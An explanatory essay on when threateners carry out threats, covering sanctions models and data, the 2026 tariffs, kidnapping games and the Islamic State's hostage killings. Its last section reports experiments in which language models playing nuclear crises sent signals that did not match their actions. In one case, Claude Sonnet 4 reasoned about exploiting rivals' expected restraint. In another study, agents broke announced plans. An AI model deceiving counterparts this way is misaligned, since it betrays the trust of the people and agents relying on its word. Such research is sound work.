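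The target of a sanction knows more than the threatener does about its own stockpiles, other suppliers and smugglers, and so about how much the sanction would hurt. The threatener can't learn this by asking, because every target would say the sanction would barely hurt.

### A threat as a calculated risk

Suppose a sanction would harm the target by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the target knows the amount. Imposing the sanction would harm the threatener by 20. The threatener gains as much from any concession as the target loses. Assume for now that the threatener always carries out its threat if the target refuses to concede, and that the target knows this.

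The target refuses a demand of d if the sanction would do less than d of harm, which has a probability of d/100. The threatener's average result is therefore

d × (1 − d/100) − 20 × d/100 = 0.8d − d²/100.

The threatener's average gain is highest when the demand, d, is 40. The target then yields six times out of ten, and the threatener gains 40. The other four times the target refuses, and the threatener loses 20 by imposing the sanction. Its average gain is 16, compared with 12 for a demand of either 20 or 60. So a threatener that chooses the best demand will still sometimes carry out its threat. The targets that refuse haven't made a mistake either, because they would have lost more by yielding than they do from the sanction.

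The more a sanction would cost the threatener to impose, the less it should demand. If imposing the sanction cost 60, the best demand would be 20, and only 20% of targets would refuse it. If imposing it cost nothing, the best demand would be 50, and half of targets would refuse.

The sanctions that the threatener has to impose are the weak ones. In the original example, on average, they do 20 units of harm, whereas the targets that yielded would have lost 70. Anyone who studied only imposed sanctions would therefore underestimate what the threats achieved.

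Nobody can tell beforehand which targets will refuse. If the threatener could, it would ask them for less. Gartzke (1999) makes this point about war in *War Is in the Error Term*, and concludes that explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Private information explains why the target refused, but not why the threatener would then impose the sanction. In Fearon's model, one country seizes something and the other fights for it only if it prefers war to giving way. But the threatener in the example is in Alice's position, and would save 20 by dropping the threat. It needs another reason to go ahead, such as its reputation with other targets, anger at home, or a hope that the sanction will change the target's mind once it starts to hurt.

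The threatener might also be tempted to lower its demand. If the target refuses a demand of 40, the threatener can infer that the sanction would harm the target by less than 40. A second demand of 10 would then bring in 2.5 on average, which is better than losing 20 by imposing the sanction. But if targets expected a lower second demand, some would refuse the first even though the sanction would hurt them badly.

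### When somebody has misjudged

The same example shows what happens when one side gets something wrong. In each row below, the threatener chooses the demand that looks best to it and carries out its threat whenever it believes the target has refused.

| What goes wrong | Demand | Threats carried out | Threatener's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40% | +16 |
| The threatener thinks the harm could be as high as 200 | 90 | 90% | −9 |
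| Yielding costs the target 30 more than the threatener realises | 40 | 70% | −2 |
| Targets see only an even chance that the threatener will act | 40 | 80% | −8 |
| The threatener mistakes one in ten concessions for a refusal | 40 | 46% | +15 |

Governments probably often overestimate the harm a sanction does. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, argue that the cost to the target is mostly that of adjusting, which it pays once. A sanction that cuts off $3 million of trade a year doesn't cost the target $3 million every year, because firms find other customers or suppliers, look for ways around the law, or break it. Once the target has adjusted, it has little reason to yield.

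A threatener that misjudges the target's resolve underestimates what the target would lose by giving in. Sanctions can increase patriotism and support for the regime, and so raise what its leaders would lose by yielding. Fearon thinks that leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve during a crisis. But he knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign that it was stronger than they had thought, and he suspects that limits on reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than military secrets do.

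A target's doubts do much less damage if the threatener knows about them. In the table's fourth case, a threatener that knew about them would demand only 15, be refused 30% of the time, and still make a small net gain.

Hovi and colleagues ask why imposed sanctions ever succeed, given that the threat of them has already failed. A threat may fail because the target doesn't believe it, prefers the sanctions to yielding, or expects sanctions whether it yields or not. Imposing the sanctions can then succeed only if the target was wrong and finds this out. Hovi and colleagues offer a case of each mistake as an illustration, not as proof.

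- In 1933 Britain threatened to restrict Soviet imports unless Moscow dropped the trial of six British citizens accused of spying and sabotage. The trial went ahead, and two of them went to prison. Britain imposed a broad embargo a week later. Talks had begun by June, and soon afterwards the prisoners were free. The quick reversal suggests that Moscow had thought Britain was bluffing.
- Rhodesia's white government expected the sanctions that followed its declaration of independence in 1965 to fade away. They didn't, and they strengthened the black opposition. By 1976 the government was ready to accept majority rule, though guerrilla war and the loss of South African support may have mattered more than the sanctions.
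- Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing of 1988, partly because it believed that the United States would block the lifting of sanctions even if it complied. It gave them up after a United Nations resolution stated that the UN sanctions would then be suspended.

Mistaking compliance for refusal is worse for the target, which suffers the harm after giving the threatener what it wanted. In the table's last row, 6 of every 46 threats carried out are against targets that had yielded. Iraq may be a real example. Before the 2003 invasion, sanctions and inspections had apparently left Saddam Hussein without weapons of mass destruction, but the inspectors couldn't be certain. The political scientists George Lopez and David Cortright argue that the sanctions had made it impossible for him to rebuild the weapons, so this was not quite a case of yielding. The effect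 was similar, because Iraq no longer had what its enemies wanted it to give up and couldn't prove that.

### How many refused threats governments carry out

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset records threats as well as sanctions, so it can be used to estimate how often threateners carry out their threats. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi describe how they built it in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (2014). Researchers searched news archives for possible cases and summarized each one. Coders then recorded the demand, the threat, the expected costs and the outcome. Each case has one target. A threat can be an official's statement, a draft law, or a law that will bring sanctions if the target does something. A case ends if the news doesn't mention the threat again for a year. The dataset excludes restrictions that serve only domestic economic policy.

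The dataset has 1,412 cases, and governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them, or 60%. Because the cases include threats that worked and sanctions that nobody had publicly threatened, this figure doesn't show how often governments carried out failed threats. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version covering 1971 to 2000, in which 178 of the 510 sanctions imposed had no recorded threat before them.

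Morgan and Kobayashi followed 625 threats for which they had the information they needed.

| What happened | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target yielded, fully or partly, to the threat | 134 | 21% of threats |
| The target refused | 491 | 79% of threats |
| The threatener imposed sanctions after a refusal | 285 | 58% of refusals |
| The target then yielded, fully or partly | 93 | 33% of sanctions imposed |

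The execution rate is 58%, compared with 43% for the students who threatened each other in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment. The true rate is probably higher, because Morgan and Kobayashi count a negotiated settlement as a refusal, although a threatener that has settled has nothing left to carry out. Of the 262 threats in the whole dataset that ended in a concession or a settlement before any sanctions, at least 134 ended in concessions, so at most 128 ended in settlements. Removing 128 settlements from the refusals would raise the execution rate to 79%, so the true rate lies between 58% and 79%.

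Some sanctions with no recorded threat probably followed a private one, and including them would raise the rate. The coders also counted threats by individual legislators, who can't impose sanctions themselves, so such a threat may lapse without the government having backed down.

Targets refused about twice as often as in the worked example. This could mean that the threatening governments make a lot of mistakes, or that they don't mind refusals much. They dropped up to 42% of refused threats, and a threatener that can drop a threat with little harm to itself has good reason to make one even if the target may refuse.

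Imposing sanctions differs from pressing Alice's button because the target can still yield, as it did in a third of the cases (last row of the table). At those odds, imposing a sanction at a loss of 20 makes sense if a concession would be worth more than about 61. Some of the 285 threats carried out were therefore reasonable attempts to win a concession, and the 58% figure overstates how often governments carry out threats that can no longer benefit them.

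Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether the two sides behave as bargaining theory predicts, and found little support for the theory. The model they used predicts that threats work better when the issue matters more to the threatener, but in the data they worked worse. It also predicts fewer sanctions against targets that would suffer greatly, because a target that refuses despite the pain must be tough, but governments imposed more. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that threateners and targets take little account of each other, at least in the way the theory assumes.

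This result is a problem for the model, but it doesn't refute Fearon's more general point. The coders relied mostly on press reports to classify costs as minor, major or severe, and Morgan and Kobayashi inferred how much an issue mattered from its type. A target's private information is what reporters and coders are least likely to see. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that most governments calculate as carefully as the threatener who demands 40.

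### Voters and other governments

One reply is that leaders often know sanctions won't work and impose them to please voters or impress other countries. If so, imposing them isn't an error, because it serves the leaders' reputation, just as publishing one victim's files helps a ransomware gang frighten the next.

Some evidence suggests that whether a country carries out its threats affects how other countries respond to later ones. Peterson, in *Sending a Message*, studied American threats of sanctions between 1971 and 2000. When the United States had recently backed down from a threat, the next target was less likely to yield. The evidence that imposing sanctions made the next target more likely to yield was weaker.

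Hovi and colleagues include voters in their model. Suppose that if a leader did nothing after a refusal, public anger would do him 30 units of harm. Mild sanctions would reduce that to 5 but do him another 10 units of harm themselves, for a total of 15. He therefore imposes mild sanctions even if he is certain that the target won't yield, unless tougher sanctions would be better still.

But this leader would have been better off if he had never entered the dispute. If he started it with a threat, he either took a risk that went badly or misjudged the target. Public anger explains why he didn't back down, but we still need private information or error to explain why he threatened a target that was going to refuse. Only a leader whose gains at home from the sanctions outweigh his losses from them could make the threat expecting a refusal and be content with the result.

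The timing of concessions gives some support to error as an explanation. Morgan and Kobayashi cite earlier research which found that targets that yield to imposed sanctions do so within months rather than years. This fits with targets having misjudged the threat and soon realized their mistake, as the Soviet Union seems to have done in 1933. It doesn't prove misjudgment, because a target may also hold out for a while just to enjoy the forbidden policy a little longer. For the two-thirds of imposed sanctions that failed, the failure alone can't show whether the threatener had misjudged the target or was acting with an audience in mind.

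### The forced-labour tariffs of 2026

A recent American case shows that these motives can be hard to tell apart. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. WKYU's *A defiant Trump imposes replacement tariffs on biggest U.S. trading partners* (2026) reports that he promised the same day to replace them by other means. He first used a law that allowed a worldwide tariff of 10% for 150 days.

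In June the administration proposed new tariffs on countries that it said were failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. According to KIRO 7's *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, some governments tightened their enforcement, and India's proposed rate fell from 12.5% to 10%. On 24 July, as a temporary tariff expired, the administration imposed the new tariffs on 60 trading partners that supply 99% of American imports. Brazil called its 12.5% tariff arbitrary and said it would start a process that could lead to retaliation.

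On paper, the administration made a demand, many countries failed to meet it, and the administration carried out its threat. But India's concession lowered its tariff by only 2.5 percentage points, so most of the tariff didn't depend on yielding. The administration also doesn't seem to have misjudged its targets. Buchwald (2026), in *Trump launches new tariff push targeting dozens of countries*, writes that officials told reporters they didn't expect the countries to end the practice soon and were prepared to keep the tariffs.

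Critics in Congress called the forced-labour argument a pretext, while a senior official insisted that the administration cared deeply about the issue. The timing and breadth of the tariffs make the critics' reading more plausible. If they are right, the tariffs resemble Alice's wall, which she wanted to build anyway, and there would be no reason to count them in TIES as a threat carried out. But some governments did tighten their rules in response to the demand, so it wasn't entirely empty.

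A wish for broad public approval doesn't explain the policy well either. In November 2026 the administration proposed further tariffs on 14 major trading partners, three weeks after its party lost the midterm elections. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said tariffs had hurt the economy. According to people familiar with Trump's thinking cited in *For Trump, doubling down on tariffs is about power, not popularity* (2026), he saw tariffs as a way to win concessions, raise money and court blue-collar voters, and he was eager to show he could still exercise power. Yale's Budget Lab estimated that tariffs cost American households $900 a year. The president doesn't pay that bill himself, so carrying out the threat costs him much less than it costs the country.

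## Kidnappers and the Islamic State hostages of 2014

An ordinary kidnapper who kills his captive loses his leverage and risks a murder charge, so carrying out his threat harms him far more than imposing a tariff harms a president. Reinhard Selten, who described the chain-store paradox, studied the kidnapper's threat in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). In his model, kidnappers sometimes kill the captive because they lose their tempers.

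### A kidnapper with a temper

*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's game before extending it. A kidnapper decides whether to seize someone. If he does, he hides the captive and demands a ransom, D. The family offers C, an amount between nothing and D. He then releases the captive for C or kills the captive, and the police catch the kidnapper with probability q in either case.

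| How the game ends | Kidnapper gets | Family gets |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Kidnapper releases the captive and escapes | C | −C |
| Kidnapper releases the captive, police catch him | −X | 0 |
| Kidnapper kills the captive and escapes | −Y | −W |
| Kidnapper kills the captive, police catch him | −Z | −W |

X, Y, Z and W are all positive, and Z is at least as large as X. If the police catch the kidnapper after a release, the family gets its ransom back.

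A kidnapper who only calculates never kills. Releasing the captive is worth (1 − q)C − qX to him and killing is worth −(1 − q)Y − qZ, which is less even when the family offers nothing. A family that knew this would offer nothing. Selten therefore assumed that a low offer might enrage the kidnapper into killing, with probability

a(1 − C/D).

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures the kidnapper's temper. If a is 0.3, a family that offers nothing faces a 30% chance that he kills the captive. Offering a quarter of the demand reduces this to 22.5%, and paying in full reduces it to zero.

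The family pays in full if the demand is no more than a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q), where a is the chance that the kidnapper kills the captive if offered nothing, W is the dollar loss the family would consider as bad as the captive's death, and q is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. Suppose a is 0.3, W is $1 million and q is 0.2. The family then pays any demand up to about $288,000. If the kidnapper asks for $400,000, the family's best offer is about $158,000, which leaves an 18% chance that the captive is killed. If the demand is above about $536,000, the family offers nothing and accepts the 30% risk.

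A kidnapper who knows how much the family would pay does best by demanding the $288,000. The family pays and nobody dies. If he overestimates how much they would pay, he asks for too much, the family refuses, and the captive may die. As with sanctions, the refusal happens only when there is an error or private information.

The family pays because of the kidnapper's temper, since it would pay no ransom if a were zero. Selten doesn't explain where the temper comes from, and the straight-line formula is only a convenient guess. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that a kidnapper might react this way if he believed the family could pay but chose not to. They also propose a version in which he sometimes kills even after full payment, which would give families less reason to pay.

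### Catching more of the killers

Police may put more effort into finding a kidnapper who has killed. Iqbal and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities of capture after a release and after a killing, and assume that the family suffers more if a killer stays free. When capture is more likely after a killing, a calculating kidnapper has even more reason to release the captive, and kidnapping becomes less attractive.

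The extra effort can also lower the ransom. Suppose the captive's death costs the family $1 million if the killer escapes and $800,000 if the police catch him, and the chance of capture starts at 20% whether the kidnapper kills or releases the captive. Raising that chance to 60% only after a killing lowers the kidnapper's best demand from about $277,000 to $254,000. Raising it to 60% only after a release would double the demand to about $554,000, because a family that is more likely to get its money back will agree to pay more.

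Killing the captive can become the rational choice if the kidnapper is more likely to be caught after releasing him, as might happen when the captive has seen the kidnapper's face and could identify him. But better policing does not deter a kidnapper who is already in a rage, because in both versions the chance of an angry killing depends only on the offer.

Both versions also assume that a kidnapper loses something by killing the captive, even if he escapes. Suppose instead that the killing is worth V to him and that he has little fear of the police. He will then release the captive if the offer is above V and kill him if it is below, so his threat is credible even if he never acts in anger. This describes the Islamic State's treatment of its Western hostages fairly well.

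### One captor and two kinds of government

The Islamic State is a jihadist group that held large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Position on Sentencing* (2022), three of its British members, Mohammed Emwazi, Alexanda Kotey and El Shafee Elsheikh, ran a network of at least nine prisons in Syria between November 2012 and February 2015. They held 26 hostages from 12 countries there, mainly journalists and aid workers. The hostages called them "the Beatles" because of their accents.

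| Hostages held in Syria | Position on ransom | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 continental Europeans | Several governments reportedly paid | 14 went free |
| 4 Americans | Government refused | The group killed 3, and 1 died in captivity |
| 3 Britons | Government refused | The group killed 2, and 1 has never been found |

The European and American figures come from *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study of Western hostages by the think tank New America, and the British figures come from Stars and Stripes (2021). The Islamic State also killed two Japanese hostages. Ferran and Keneally, citing security officials, put the ransoms for several of the freed Europeans at $2 million to $3 million each. European governments generally deny paying.

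The American government refused to pay a ransom for James Foley, a journalist the group had seized in November 2012. Officials also threatened some families with prosecution if they tried to pay one themselves, as the writer Lawrence Wright recounts in KVNF's *'New Yorker' On Secret Civilian Efforts To Save America's ISIS Hostages* (2015).

Foley's captors first made contact about a year after taking him. Philip Balboni, who ran GlobalPost, the news site Foley worked for, told WTVR (2014) that they sent six emails and "never really negotiated". They wanted 100 million euros or the release of Muslim prisoners. They let the family ask three questions that only Foley could answer, and sent back the right answers. In their last email, on 13 August 2014, after the United States had started bombing the group, they threatened to kill him. They also complained, according to Digital Journal, that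 other governments had accepted "cash transactions", and said they had offered prisoner exchanges too. Six days later the group posted a video of Emwazi beheading him.

Over the next three months the group released videos showing that it had killed the American journalist Steven Sotloff, the British aid workers David Haines and Alan Henning, and the American aid worker Peter Kassig. A former hostage testified that the three captors had told the fourth American, the aid worker Kayla Mueller, that they would hold her forever if nobody paid. Her family received ransom demands until September 2014, around the time the group's leader began to rape her repeatedly. In February 2015 they learned by email that she was dead, but how she died is still unclear.

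When Kotey pleaded guilty, he told the court he had never doubted that refusal would end in the hostages' death or indefinite detention. By that description, the group carried out its threat against all seven Americans and Britons. Counting only the killings it filmed, it carried out the threat against five of the seven, or 71%. That is well above the rate for the students who threatened each other over $20, and within the range for governments that threatened sanctions. Seven hostages of one captor are too few to support a general rate, but their cases show that a refusal can be fatal for people who had no part in it.

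The captors also began harming the hostages long before killing them. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Fox News, found that they singled out the Americans and Britons for the worst torture, largely because their governments wouldn't pay ransoms.

### What the killings cost the group

At the European price, seven hostages would have brought in $14 million to $21 million. But the two governments had made clear that they wouldn't pay, and once that refusal was final, the group had little ransom money to lose by killing them. The hostages might still have been useful in a prisoner exchange or as shields against bombing, and a family might have found a way to pay privately. Even so, New America considers Western ransoms a minor part of the group's income.

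The killings also brought the group benefits. By September 2014, more than nine in ten Americans had heard about the beheadings. Jenkins (2018) writes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that killing a hostage can show terrorists' conviction, attract recruits, and put pressure on other countries whose citizens they hold. It can also let them blame the victim's government for being too stubborn to save him.

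The captors used killing as a bargaining tool. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIS Militants Charged With Deaths Of Americans In Syria*, they took a group of European hostages to an open grave in April 2014 and made them kneel beside it, holding signs pleading for their release. Emwazi then shot a Syrian prisoner in front of them while Elsheikh filmed, and Elsheikh told one of the Europeans that he was next. The indictment describes this as part of the negotiations for the Europeans and mentions no ransom demand for the Syrian.

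The method also worked on other targets. The Islamic State held more than 200 Assyrian Christians and demanded a ransom for each. It killed three of them on video, for reasons nobody has explained. A fund-raiser told the Associated Press that everybody then "went crazy" and money came in from all over the world. The Islamic State eventually freed 226 of the hostages.

Killing a hostage was valuable partly for its effect on the next target, as carrying out a threat is for ransomware gangs. This can't fully explain Foley's death, because several of the European hostages had already gone free and the video couldn't have hurried their ransoms. In the video, Emwazi blamed American air strikes and threatened to kill Sotloff next. The killing didn't stop the bombing, and an American strike killed Emwazi in November 2015. But the group could value humiliating the United States whether or not the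 bombing stopped. Jenkins considers vengeance and demoralising the enemy to be primary aims of jihadist kidnappers. Vengeance is close to spite, while demoralising the enemy serves a war the group was already fighting.

The killings did have drawbacks. Kotey and Elsheikh are serving life sentences, and the videos may have strengthened Western support for the war. But men who had joined an army at war with most of its neighbours already ran a high risk of death or prison. The group as a whole probably gained from killing hostages whom nobody would ransom.

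### How to misread such a captor

Someone who assumed that the captors wanted only money would have treated the 100 million euros as an opening bid and waited for it to come down. They would also have taken the last email for a bluff, since the captors would get no ransom for a dead hostage. According to Strobel and Irish, Foley's family and friends hoped that this interpretation was right.

After the killings, the same observer might have decided that the captors were irrational. In Selten's game with a at 0.3, captors who are offered nothing would kill five or more of seven hostages only about 3% of the time. Raising a to 0.7 or higher would fit the facts, but it would mean the kidnappers were unusually hot-tempered, and these men were methodical. They collected email addresses, answered proof-of-life questions, released hostages when they received the money, and spread the filmed killings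 over three months.

A captor who puts a positive value on killing fits both parts of this record. If the group valued a filmed killing at $1 million, it would sell a hostage for $2 million and kill one for whom it could get nothing. The two theories also have different implications for a family. With Selten's kidnapper, every extra dollar reduces the danger a little. With a captor who values the killing at $1 million, an offer of $900,000 achieves nothing, while $1.1 million saves the hostage. Delay is also more dangerous with such a captor, because the killing may become more valuable to him while the family is raising money. The start of American bombing probably raised its value to the group.

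In Shavell and Spier's game with a known last round, nobody pays a threatener who gains from carrying out the threat. A kidnapper avoids this problem by releasing the hostage, because the kidnapper can then no longer carry out that threat, so a single payment can be enough.

It is less certain that the group ever meant to sell Foley. It demanded about $132 million for him, at least 44 times what it reportedly accepted for a European. Bergen and Schneider (2014) thought the demand was never serious, and Balboni said much the same in East Idaho News' *Could Money Have Saved James Foley?*. Jenkins notes that terrorists sometimes make demands they know the other side will refuse, as an excuse for a murder they already want. If that happened here, Foley's death, like Alice's wall, shouldn't count as an executed threat. But the proof-of-life answers, the talk of prisoner exchanges and the months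 of emails to Mueller's family suggest that the captors were willing to trade. They would probably have accepted a huge price and didn't much mind that nobody would pay it.

### Hostages and their governments' policies

New America's database covers at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016.

| Nationality | Hostages | Killed by their captors | Share |
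|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Among hostages held by jihadists, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, the American military academy, with similar results. Jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

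Ransom policy explains only part of the difference. The United States and Britain fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, so their citizens were more likely to be captured by people who wanted to kill them. The Islamic State and its predecessors killed 13 of the 15 Americans they took hostage, and those deaths alone make up nearly a third of the American total.

France is a useful comparison because jihadists dislike it for many of the same reasons, yet its citizens go free far more often. In 2010 the French government resolved to pay less and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database came after that. But at least five of the 12 were connected with actual or threatened raids, and France never stopped paying ransoms altogether. The pattern suggests that policy matters, but it doesn't show how much of the extra danger came from refusing to pay.

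These percentages are not execution rates, because the totals include hostages who were ransomed, rescued by soldiers, or held by captors who never made a demand. Quiet settlements may be missing from the data. An American government unit set up in 2015 says it oversaw the release of about 100 hostages in its early years, a quarter of them from terrorist groups, but has given no details. If the missing cases mostly ended well, the published death rates are too high.

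Captors sometimes drop a threat after their demand is refused. Jenkins describes how Turkish guerrillas seized four American airmen in 1971 and demanded $400,000. Turkey refused to pay, and the kidnappers let the airmen go and fled when they thought the police were closing in. In Uruguay in 1970, the Tupamaro guerrillas demanded the release of 150 prisoners in exchange for three foreigners. The government refused, and the guerrillas killed one hostage, freed another six months later, reportedly for a ransom from his family, and released the third after he had a heart attack.

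### Whether refusal prevents later kidnappings

The American policy dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. One of its demands was the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that his government would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard this on the news, and within hours they had killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins writes that American officials had until then mainly wanted to keep responsibility with the country where a kidnapping happened. Deterrence later became the main argument for refusing kidnappers' demands.

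The argument for never paying ransoms is that kidnappers will stop taking people for whom they never get paid. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found support for it. They compared kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries, which differed in how often they made concessions, using a statistical model that identifies when the rate of kidnapping changes. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the period from 1978, the effect was 26% to 57%.

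Neither New America nor Loertscher and Milton found a clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens terrorists took. Loertscher and Milton argue that jihadists usually seize whoever is available. In some countries, criminal gangs kidnap a foreigner and then look for a terrorist group to buy him. Americans are the most common victims in New America's data, ahead of Italians, even though the US government refuses to pay ransoms and Italy's reportedly pays.

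These findings conflict less than they seem to. Refusal might prevent many kidnappings of Americans and still leave them the most often kidnapped nationality, because so many work abroad and so many groups want to take them. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could reach, and nobody has good figures for that. Jenkins's count is also small, at 356 kidnappings of Americans in 47 years, or about eight a year.

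The policies differ less in practice than their names suggest. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers got concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of ten countries known for paying. The concessions for Americans often came from someone other than the American government, such as an employer or the local government, so a kidnapper could still gain from holding an American even if Washington conceded nothing.

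Even if Brandt and colleagues are right, refusing to pay ransoms doesn't necessarily save hostages' lives. Suppose jihadists kidnap 100 people from a country that refuses, and kill 47 of them, the West Point rate for Americans. If paying led to 87% more kidnappings, there would be 187 hostages, and the captors would kill about 22 of them at the 12% rate for other Westerners. Paying would save about 25 lives but put another 87 people through captivity. Refusal would result in fewer deaths only if the captors killed less than about 22% of the refusing country's hostages.

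This calculation is biased toward paying ransoms, because it attributes the whole gap in death rates to policy and ignores how the kidnappers spend the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. A few million dollars buys a lot of rifles, and hostage databases don't include the people killed with them. Refusing to pay still seems likely to make things worse for current hostages, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that refusal protects others.

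Jenkins found a clearer pattern in what happened to the kidnappers. In the 1970s Brazil gave in to their demands, Uruguay refused, and in Argentina the government refused while companies paid enormous ransoms. Kidnapping declined in all three countries by the middle of the decade as the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely pay, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

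### Captors who want only the money

Jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages in the West Point data, while other captors killed 6%. The British government's policy was the same in both cases, so the captors' aims probably explain much of the difference. But payment must explain some of it too. Jenkins thinks some of the other captors wanted money and got it from families or employers. These kidnappers rarely meet a final refusal, so the 6% figure doesn't measure how often they would kill after one.

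In some places, criminal kidnapping has become a fairly orderly trade. Insurers sell ransom policies and keep negotiators on call, and in the 1990s Jenkins's team at the security firm Kroll dealt with a new kidnapping about every two weeks. A criminal gang that kills its captive loses the ransom and any money it has spent, and gains no propaganda.

The calculation changes if the gang has several captives. If it holds ten, each worth the same ransom, killing one loses it a tenth of the potential ransom. The gang still gains overall if the killing makes the other nine families at least 11 percentage points more likely to pay. With two captives, killing one could be worthwhile only if it turned a certain refusal into a certain payment. Jenkins says negotiators worry about this when kidnappers hold many people. The Assyrians' captors killed little more than 1% of their hostages and frightened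 the families of all the rest.

Sometimes a kidnapper kills because he doesn't know how else to end the kidnapping. Antonio Savasta led the Venice branch of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group. Jenkins thought Savasta could plan a kidnapping but had no idea how to negotiate. In 1981 his group seized Giuseppe Taliercio, a chemical company executive, and murdered him after 47 days despite desperate efforts to reach a deal. Six months later it kidnapped an American general, James Dozier. The earlier murder gave the authorities a rough deadline, and Italian commandos freed Dozier on the 42nd day.

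## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Records of kidnappings usually contain very little about how the captors decided what to do. Researchers can study language models' decisions more closely, because a model can play through an invented crisis many times and write out its reasoning before each move. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the fullest experiment of this kind. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

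### How the games worked

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had the better nuclear forces, and the other, Beta, had the bigger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It could also state publicly how it would respond to its rival's behaviour. Both models chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

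The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number, which the models didn't see. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). Payne assigned 0 to returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 to all-out conventional war, 350 to a nuclear threat against the other side's forces, 450 to one tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 to a nuclear attack on the capital and other cities.

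Few of the strikes in these games are clear cases of carrying out a threat for no gain. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model that carried out a threat against a rival that held back usually moved closer to winning, whereas Alice gains nothing by pressing her button and loses $500.

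### What the models signalled and what they did

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Payne counts an action as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. On average, Claude acted 27 points above its signals and GPT-5.2 acted 8 points below them. The last column is the closest to a count of unkept threats, but only a rough one, because a signal announces the next move without demanding anything.

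Payne thinks Claude built trust in order to exploit it. Its actions below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of those between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled, as did 60% of those above 500. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the study, Payne quotes Claude reasoning that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses" and that a dramatic escalation would take advantage of this.

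But some of that pattern comes from how the options are arranged on the scale. The conventional options all lie between 3 and 100, so a model could signal a diplomatic protest (3), send troops across the border (50), and still count as matching. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, so being one step off counts as a mismatch. A very aggressive action also has many more options below it than above it, so a mismatched signal will probably be milder. Claude's reasoning suggests that it sometimes meant to mislead, but a model that chose its signals carelessly would produce fairly similar percentages.

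How often a model does what it says also depends heavily on the game. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Across the games, Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10% to 99%.

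In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans. Some breaches did no harm. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off and looks more like an unkept threat than a broken promise.

### The 285 conditional threats

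Payne also counted 285 threats with an explicit "if you do X, I will do Y" structure. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them, Claude made 34, and Gemini made the remaining 10. The other side acted less aggressively on the next turn after 77 of the threats (27%). The rate was 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude, even though Payne found that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with matching action, while Claude's actions stayed closer to what it said.

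These figures don't show how often models carried out their threats when the other side defied them. Payne's count records only whether the other side's next action was milder, not whether it defied the threat or whether the threatener then followed through. Suppose GPT-5.2 threatens to retaliate if Claude uses a nuclear weapon, and Claude continues a conventional attack at the same level. Claude has complied, but the threat counts as a failure. If Claude instead replaces a large nuclear strike with a smaller one, it has defied the threat, but the threat counts as a success. It is also unclear how often models eased off when nobody had threatened them, so the threats may have had little to do with the 27%.

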